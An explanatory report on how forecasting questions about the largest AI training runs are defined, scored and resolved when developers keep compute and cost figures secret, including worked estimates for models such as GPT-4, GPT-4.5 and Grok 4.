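# How forecasts about frontier AI training runs are resolved when the data are unpublished

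## How forecasting questions are settled and what developers stopped publishing

A forecasting question is a question about an unknown fact, with a stated rule and date for deciding the answer. Several forecasting platforms host such questions about the largest AI training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a language model writes in reply to a given text. Forecasters estimate how much computation or money the largest run up to a given date will take. The developers (the companies and laboratories that train the models) know these figures but mostly keep them private, even though someone must still decide the answer when the date arrives.

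The forecasts matter to people who try to predict when future AI capabilities will arrive and to people who write law. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has tracked progress in AI closely enough to inform many predictions of what later systems will be able to do, as Epoch AI noted in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI models and estimates figures for those whose developers publish none. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Lawmakers who set a fixed threshold need a forecast because the number of models above it keeps growing. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80,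 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### The parts of a question

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has all the usual parts of a forecasting question. RAND, an American research organisation, put it on its forecasting platform in September 2025. Forecasters give a probability that a U.S. entity will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before 1 June 2027, and a separate probability for non-U.S. entities. The resolution criteria are the written rules that define what counts as each answer and name the documents or datasets, called resolution sources, used to decide it. Here the sources are the developers' own statements and Epoch AI's estimates, and the statements take precedence. RAND's administrators are the resolver, the body that declares the answer. Under a fallback clause, they turn to experts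 or other research organisations if developers have said nothing and Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. The criteria also provide for annulment, which means closing the question without an answer so that no forecast on it earns a score. RAND will annul the question if it emerges that a model published before the opening date had already reached 10^27 operations.

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract because forecasters agree in advance to how they will be scored. Only its administrators can resolve a question, which means declaring the answer. They can also close a question without an answer, marking it Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain or Annulled if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. When training figures are secret, a question is more likely to be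 marked Ambiguous than Annulled, because Metaculus reserves Ambiguous for cases in which reports conflict or the available information doesn't address the point.

### Scoring a forecast

After resolution the platform compares each forecast with the declared answer. The simplest common formula for a yes/no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)^2

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to Yes, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower is better. A forecaster who puts 70% on Yes scores (0.7 − 1)^2 = 0.09 if the answer is Yes and (0.7 − 0)^2 = 0.49 if it is No. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. For comparison, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for its own combined prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. (Some platforms add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every figure.)

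The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief. If a forecaster believes that Yes has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)^2 + (1 − q)p^2 = q(1 − q) + (p − q)^2

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q). The second term is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25.

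The o in the formula is the resolver's declaration, which may differ from the fact. This difference matters a good deal when the quantity is secret. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a run will pass 10^27 operations, but thinks the resolver would find out about it only 75% of the time. If the resolver never declares a false Yes, the forecaster's best report is 60%. A reader who takes that 60% as the chance of the event would underestimate the forecaster's actual 80%, even though the forecaster was honest and the scoring rule worked as it should.

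### The size of a training run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Older papers sometimes use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

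The thresholds 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 rise by a factor of ten at each step. The table below lists them alongside GPT-3 and PaLM, a 2022 Google model. The last column assumes a cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the practical speed of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip.

| Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3 | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
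| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 1 | 2.2 hours |
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 8 | 17 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 318 | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3,185 | 289 days |

When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question, the largest model in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the question's threshold of 10^27. Epoch AI takes 4.6 times a year as the growth trend for the largest runs. At that rate, training compute doubles in about five and a half months, and the question stays open for more than twenty months.

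### From published tables to silence

Developers used to publish training compute routinely. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and gave its training compute, along with its 175 billion parameters and the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could include a table of training FLOP for every model it discussed. The table covered five model families from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, ranging from a LaMDA with 2.1 million parameters to PaLM with 540 billion. For the largest versions of Gopher, Chinchilla and LaMDA, the compute in that table is almost exactly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer who published those two numbers had in effect published the compute as well.

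OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, does not disclose the training compute. It also omits the model's size, the hardware, the training method and the construction of the dataset, so readers cannot estimate the compute by multiplying parameters by tokens. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness. The report includes charts with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. OpenAI reported that it predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its compute, but did not give the absolute amounts.

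The best record of what has happened since is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies each year on 100 disclosure items. Disclosure partly recovered in 2024, when several companies revealed the compute and hardware behind their flagship models for the first time, but the recovery did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Nine of the items concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the duration, the hardware, the compute provider, the energy, carbon and water involved, and the division of compute among teams. IBM and the business-software company Writer disclosed all nine. DeepSeek disclosed four, AI21 Labs and Meta two each, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI one each. Anthropic,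 Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI disclosed none.

Google and xAI each earned their single point for naming who supplied the computing, the only compute item that more than half of the companies satisfied. Only IBM and Writer published the amount of compute in the final run, and only they published what their models cost. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer gave a total of $7–8 million. Both models are small for the field. DeepSeek's four items are more useful for questions about the frontier because they include the hardware and the length of the final run, which an outsider can use to estimate the compute.

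The index's overall average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but part of that fall reflects a harder test, because the researchers replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter. The compute items changed little, and at least one company stopped disclosing its figure. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. A low score doesn't always mean that the researchers missed something. They compiled the reports on Anthropic, Mistral and xAI themselves from public documents, but OpenAI submitted its own report and still scored zero on compute. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama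 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

Wan and colleagues suspect that heavy investment has led companies to see compute as a competitive advantage worth hiding, which fits the first of OpenAI's two reasons. They also point out that companies don't have to stay silent, since IBM discloses everything the researchers ask about in this area. But IBM has much less to hide, because a rival would learn little about the frontier from the size of a $2 million run.

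Some developers have published more in 2026. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six models in September, the largest with 375 billion parameters, together with their code, training data and methodology, as reported in WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). Such releases are still the exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases with downloadable parameters and found none that came with a full account of the training data. Anyone who downloads a model can find out its size, but the developer can still keep the amount of training text secret. The top four models in the capability ranking that Mozilla cites for 1 September 2026 were all closed, meaning their parameters could not be downloaded.

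### Why a maximum suffers most

The pattern of missing figures is close to the worst possible for a question about the largest run, whereas figures missing at random would do modest harm. The models that probably took the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the developers that disclose least, as Wan and colleagues found. AI21's abandoned figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP is about one eight-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

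Suppose developers complete ten large runs in a year, and their training compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP, is 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 20. The developers keep three of these figures secret.

| Missing figures | Average of known runs | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| Three at random (expected value) | 6 | 16.8 |
| The three largest | 3.3 | 5 |

Random gaps leave the average correct in expectation, because they make it too high in some cases and too low in others. The largest known run, however, can never exceed the true largest run, so it is only a lower bound. When the secret runs are the biggest ones, both figures are too low, the average by 45% and the maximum by 75%. More openness from small developers would not help, because even ninety more published runs of modest size would leave the largest known run unchanged.

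Missing compute figures affect forecasts of how many models will appear less than forecasts of the largest model, which can be badly wrong if that model's figure is the one missing. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 in its data. Its extrapolations to 2030 gave 155 models a year when it included models without compute figures and 140 when it excluded them, a difference far smaller than the one between its low and high scenarios.

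One credible figure above 10^27 FLOP is enough to resolve a threshold question such as RAND's as Yes, but published figures below that threshold can't establish No, because an unpublished run may have crossed it. Metaculus warns more generally that when an event would take substantial research to uncover, a question about it leans towards No whether or not the event happened.

Epoch AI thinks it likely that the largest models at any given time are publicly known, although news of them arrives some time after training. Their training compute is usually unpublished, but a resolver can use third-party estimates instead. Leaving out secret runs biases the answer downwards, while picking the largest of several rough estimates biases it upwards. Suppose five models each took exactly 10^26 FLOP, and an estimator's figure for each is independently equally likely to be double or half the truth. There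 is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one estimate is 2 × 10^26, in which case a resolver who picks the largest will report twice the true maximum. When both biases are present, even the direction of the error is hard to know.

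## What counts as the largest or most expensive training run

Even with access to every developer's records, a resolver would need to know what a question means by "largest training run". It could mean the largest run that took place, the largest publicly known run, or the largest run for which a named source has an estimate. The phrase also doesn't specify which stages of a model's development count as part of the run. For questions about the most expensive run, the answer also depends on the accounting method, which alone can change the cost given for GPT-4 by a factor of twenty.

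### Took place, publicly known, or estimated

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A question that asks for Epoch AI's highest estimate would resolve at that figure. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) gave 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a run that had "probably" produced Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. If so, the largest publicly known run was at least 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure, and RAND's threshold of 10^27 lies between the two. The largest actual run may have been bigger still, because a developer could have trained a larger model and not yet announced it.

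Nesov's number is based on the chips available to developers, not on anything Anthropic disclosed, so it deserves little confidence. But the example shows that Epoch AI uses "known" to mean "known and estimated". In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP. Eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute figure. The highest figure was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, and it would have been the highest even if Google had used more compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

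Naming the estimator doesn't always determine the estimate either. The same list gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, those ranges imply a total between about 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 therefore falls on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP in two publications from the same institute. Resolution criteria need to specify the dataset, the column and the day the resolver will read it.

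### Where a run begins and ends

Most of a language model's training used to be pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Post-training covers the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. When post-training took a hundredth of the compute, question writers could ignore it with little effect on the total.

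That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to get much more out of post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If a model used $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, one tenfold increase in post-training would make the two equal, and a definition limited to pre-training would then miss half the run.

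Even within Epoch AI, the definitions differ. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an article for the institute's newsletter, counts pre-training and post-training together. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the training compute field in the institute's database covers pre-training and any pre-trained models that the developer used as components, while fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Staff classify a stage as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if it plainly starts from an already trained model. Reinforcement learning on a finished base model would seem to qualify, so "training compute according to Epoch AI" could have two quite different values for the same model.

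It is harder to decide whether to count compute spent on other models. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Developers also use large models to write training text, called synthetic data. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the smaller model's training compute includes the compute that went into the larger one, but doesn't answer it.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that regulators should count everything a developer spends on a project, including data preparation, teacher models, and versions that the developer trained and then discarded. They object to guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded versions. Under such rules, they argue, developers could move work into the exempt categories to stay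 below a legal threshold. The main exemptions in their own proposal are open models and datasets that a developer got for free from others, and work that only reduces risks to society.

This is a sensible approach for a regulator, who can compel developers to hand over records. Casper and colleagues also propose itemised accounts that an auditor can check, and their broad count can't work without them. A forecasting platform has no power to demand such accounts. If its question includes every discarded version, the resolver will have to guess most of the total.

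Counting a teacher model's compute toward the models that learn from it also distorts the answer to which run is largest. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a teacher and then 10^25 FLOP on each of three smaller models that learn from it. With the teacher's compute included, each smaller model totals 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and ranks above the teacher. That total overstates the largest single computation, and adding up all four models' totals would count the teacher's compute four times.

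Whether a failed or unreleased run should count depends on the purpose of the question. If a developer uses 10^27 FLOP to train a disappointing model and then shelves it, the run should count in a question about the scale of investment but not in one about which models people can use. Epoch AI included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth in its mid-2025 list, with a preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while Meta was still training it, so a model can enter a resolution source before anyone knows whether its developer will finish it.

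The criteria must also specify whether a run is dated by when training finished or when the model was released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a question asks for the largest run by the end of 2022, the answer by training date is GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but by release date it is a model of about PaLM's size, an eighth as large. The average difference is smaller, a factor of about 2.4 for a seven-month gap if the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. RAND's question uses the training date, so a model that finishes training in May 2027 counts even if it is released that autumn.

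### What goes into the cost

The run that uses the most compute may not be the most expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-written training data takes a lot of compute but little money, while data from human workers is expensive but takes no compute. The larger difficulty is that there are several defensible ways to price the same run.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, compared the main ones. Their preferred method charges a run for the value that its hardware loses during training, plus electricity. Chips are still useful after the run, but they are worth less each year because newer ones do more for the money. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware keeps 72% of its value after a year. For a run of a few months, the hardware part of the cost is then roughly

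hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

A 90-day training run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value. Counting the value used up, along with electricity, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million, whereas buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million. The purchase price indicates how much capital a developer needs to enter the field, and the $40 million is closer to what a single model costs a company that will keep using the chips.

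An outsider can also estimate the cost by multiplying chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. This method requires less information, but its estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expect it to overstate costs for frontier developers, who own their chips or negotiate private rates.

These methods cover only the final run. To include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The loss in hardware value over GPT-4's whole development comes to $90 million. They also added the pay of researchers and engineers for GPT-4 and three other models. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total, and electricity 2–6%.

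| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: loss in hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run: cloud rental | about $80 million |
| Whole development: loss in hardware value | $90 million |
| Whole development: hardware, electricity and staff | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

The rental figure in the table assumes that GPT-4's ratio was two, the average. The range that includes staff costs comes from dividing $90 million by hardware's share of total cost, which was 47–64% across the four models.

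A question asking whether any training run before 2023 cost more than $100 million would resolve No if the cost included only hardware depreciation and electricity for the final run, and Yes if it included staff or the purchase of the hardware. The accounting method also changes the date of the first billion-dollar run by years. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4's $40 million at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year to reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Measured by hardware purchase price, GPT-4 had already reached about $800 million in 2022.

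Even with an agreed method, cost estimates have a wide margin of error. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. They could find only two models with independently known costs, both too small to show which method suits frontier models. For Meta's OPT-175B, whose training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, the rental method came out 25% too low and the preferred method 65% too low. For BLOOM, the preferred method came closer.

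Rental and ownership estimates sometimes agree. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, and it put the cost at $490 million whether it used rental prices of around $2 an hour or lost hardware value plus power. A forecaster who doubled the ownership figure to get the rental figure would have overstated it by a factor of two.

The year used to adjust for inflation matters less, but it can still decide a question when a figure lies close to the threshold. Cottier and colleagues plot their costs in 2023 dollars, while Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, prescribes 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly 18% between those years, so GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 dollars is about $34 million in 2020 dollars.

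Question writers often leave these choices to the resolver. *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is about costs above $1 billion by the end of 2026. The cost must be for a single model, not a whole research programme. But published estimates can be taken "at face value if from credible sources", and the criteria don't specify a method for calculating them. A credible report that put the purchase price of a cluster at $1 billion could arguably resolve the question as Yes, even if the run used up a tenth of the cluster's value.

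### DeepSeek's published figures

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a direct cost of about $5.6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues treat this figure as a prime example of misleadingly narrow accounting because it left out the unpublished cost of training R1, another model, which DeepSeek had used to improve V3 by distillation. They conclude that V3 actually cost much more to make.

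In September 2025 DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1 in the journal *Nature*. That sum covers turning V3's base model into R1, but not training the base model itself. V3 in turn depended on R1's answers, so each published figure leaves out the other model. Together the two figures still come to less than $6 million. If the version of R1 used to train V3 cost about as much as the published one, leaving it out lowered V3's figure only slightly. Casper and colleagues are probably right that V3 cost much more than the headline figure, but the larger omission is the earlier research and experiments, which DeepSeek excluded without giving their cost.

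How much that adds is unknown. The multiplier that Cottier and colleagues used would put V3's development at $7–22 million, but it is based on models from 2020 to 2022, and more recent evidence suggests that experiments account for a much larger share.

### Final runs and everything else

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

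The $5 billion is partly an assumption. Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and $5 billion in total. For the final runs, it estimated the cost of renting the compute to train the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025. These models included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo. Epoch AI chose the dates to allow for the delay between training and release.

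The conclusion holds under different assumptions. Final runs accounted for 12% of the total if the $1 billion was the year's research cost, and 7% if OpenAI spread the expense over four years.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their research spending in stock market filings, and Denain and Wu found a similar pattern. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and without them it drops to about 12%.

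These are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of computation are probably higher. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If final runs make twice as good use of the chips, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending corresponds to about 18% of the FLOP, still well below the roughly 45% implied by Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's total includes research that never led to a released model. Experiments have probably also grown faster than final runs.

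Epoch AI concluded that the final training run of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. As a rough illustration, a developer using the new post-training methods could match a model that had $200 million of pre-training by spending about $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch AI thinks the necessary experiments and data would have taken too long with competitors so close behind.

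Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, which would reverse the ranking. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies on a projected rise in OpenAI's research compute spending, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and that money also paid for work on other models.

### Whether to ask about total research compute instead

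People forecast the largest run mainly because training compute used to be a good guide to capability, but it has become a worse one. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold every year. The largest models were often not the best. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The answer to a question about the largest run can therefore depend on how much one company favors large runs.

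Measuring total research compute avoids most of the boundary disputes, because the total doesn't change when a developer shifts work from pre-training to reinforcement learning or trains a teacher model first. It also includes the experiments developers run to find out which methods work, which may matter more in future. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, the leading company gives 35% of its compute to research experiments, more than to training runs.

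Outsiders can follow total compute to some extent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Totals like these include the cost of answering customers' requests, so resolving a question about research requires separating out the research share. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the explorer estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and for serving their models, whether they own or rent the chips.

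The split remains a weak point because OpenAI separated "training" from "research" in its own accounts in a way that Epoch AI could not interpret, and because generating synthetic data involves much the same computation as answering a customer. A question about a total also can't be settled by a single credible announcement, as a threshold question can when the answer is Yes. Lawmakers have written their thresholds for individual models, so forecasting how many models the AI Act will cover requires forecasting each model's training compute.

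For that purpose, the final run is still the right quantity, as long as the criteria include post-training and specify how teacher models are treated and which date applies. For forecasts of how quickly developers will advance, total research compute is the better choice. Such a question should name the developer and the calendar year and ask for chip-hours or FLOP, because an answer in dollars would depend on the same accounting choices that produce figures as far apart as $40 million and $800 million for GPT-4.

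## How outsiders estimate an unpublished training run

Researchers outside a company can estimate the compute of a final training run by counting operations from the size of the model and its training text, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, working backwards from the model's test scores, or starting from the size of the data centre. Counting operations gives the best estimates but requires the company to disclose the most, so outsiders usually rely on the other methods for the newest closed models.

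### Counting operations

For each token it processes, a language model multiplies a number by each of its parameters and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. In training, a second calculation then runs backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and it takes about twice as many operations as the first. The total is six operations per parameter for every token:

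training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

When a paper describes a model's architecture in detail, Epoch AI can count the operations layer by layer instead. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, the detailed count gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP and the short formula gives 9.6 × 10^18. The difference comes mainly from 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters, which store a list of numbers for each word and need almost no arithmetic. Such parameters make up a much smaller share of a modern model, so the short formula is more accurate for modern models.

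Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the parameters. Only these active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

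### Counting chips and time

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. One of Epoch AI's examples is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model whose training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

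When a developer has published enough for both methods, outsiders can check one estimate against the other. Epoch AI's operation count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Meta used about 31 million H100-hours. The two figures agree if the chips ran at 34% of their 16-bit peak. The same calculation gives 33% for DeepSeek V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours on a chip with the same peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

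The figures for Grok 4 agree less well under the same check. Epoch AI's estimates of 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10^26 FLOP together imply 57% utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak. At 30–50% utilisation, the same chip-hours would yield only 2.6–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, which would explain the gap. Epoch AI warns that both figures rely largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague".

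If a developer has revealed only what a run cost, an estimator can divide the cost by the price of a chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then estimate the compute from that. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, using prices from the cloud company Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only a remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which it narrowed the compute to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

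### Inferring compute from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate a model's unknown compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. The final estimate is the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks.

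Developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to inefficient models would give estimates that are too high. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also declined to use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher for a given amount of training compute. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others and the curves would probably have overstated its compute. These restrictions rule out nearly every current frontier model unless someone fits new curves to recent models with known compute, and the developers of the strongest models don't publish how much they used.

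Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be used as evidence that compute improves benchmark scores, because estimators assume that it does when they make them. Epoch AI marks the method in its database so that users can filter these entries out.

### Evidence from data centres

A developer can keep quiet about a training run but can hardly hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Permits show how much power a site may draw, and satellite images show when its buildings are finished. An estimator can turn the power into a number of chips:

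number of chips = power of the site ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × building overhead)

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by one factor for server overhead (the processors and network equipment around the AI chips) and another for building overhead (cooling and power losses). Its standard factors for 2025 are 1.82 and 1.08, which give 1,376 watts per chip. For Grok 4 it used 2.03 and 1.2, which give 1,705 watts. A 150-megawatt site would therefore hold about 109,000 H100s using the standard factors, or 88,000 using the Grok 4 factors. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces some of Epoch AI's data, lists the first phase of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at 150 megawatts and 100,000 H100s.

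The number of chips at a site limits the size of a training run there but doesn't show how the chips were used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the site could complete 10^27 FLOP in 19 days. But the owner may divide the chips among experiments, several training runs and customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its models combined.

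### A worked estimate for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chip count and training time make a full hardware estimate possible. Epoch AI based the chip count on a third party's estimate and its own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It based the training time on the belief that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI sees an 80% chance that the true value lies inside it. The table treats the usual 30–50% range for utilisation as a 10th-to-90th-percentile range too, and assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The middle values are the geometric means of the low and high values.

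| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 |

The last row exaggerates the uncertainty, because all three inputs are unlikely to be low together or high together. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine as the square root of a sum of squares. The number of chips is uncertain by a factor of 1.58 either way, the length by 1.35 and the utilisation by 1.29, so the factor F for the result is given by

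(ln F)^2 = (ln 1.58)^2 + (ln 1.35)^2 + (ln 1.29)^2

F comes to 1.83, and the 80% range for the compute is 1.4–4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the number of chips, so a better count from satellite images would narrow the range more than better data on the dates or the utilisation.

The errors may not be independent. A company aiming for a fixed amount of compute would train for less time on a bigger cluster, which would make the true range narrower. OpenAI may also have used 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise the whole range. GPT-4.5 still very probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. The chance is about 98% with these inputs.

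### From operations to dollars

An estimator who has a figure in FLOP can convert it to a cost by working back to chip-hours:

cost = training compute ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation) × price of a chip-hour

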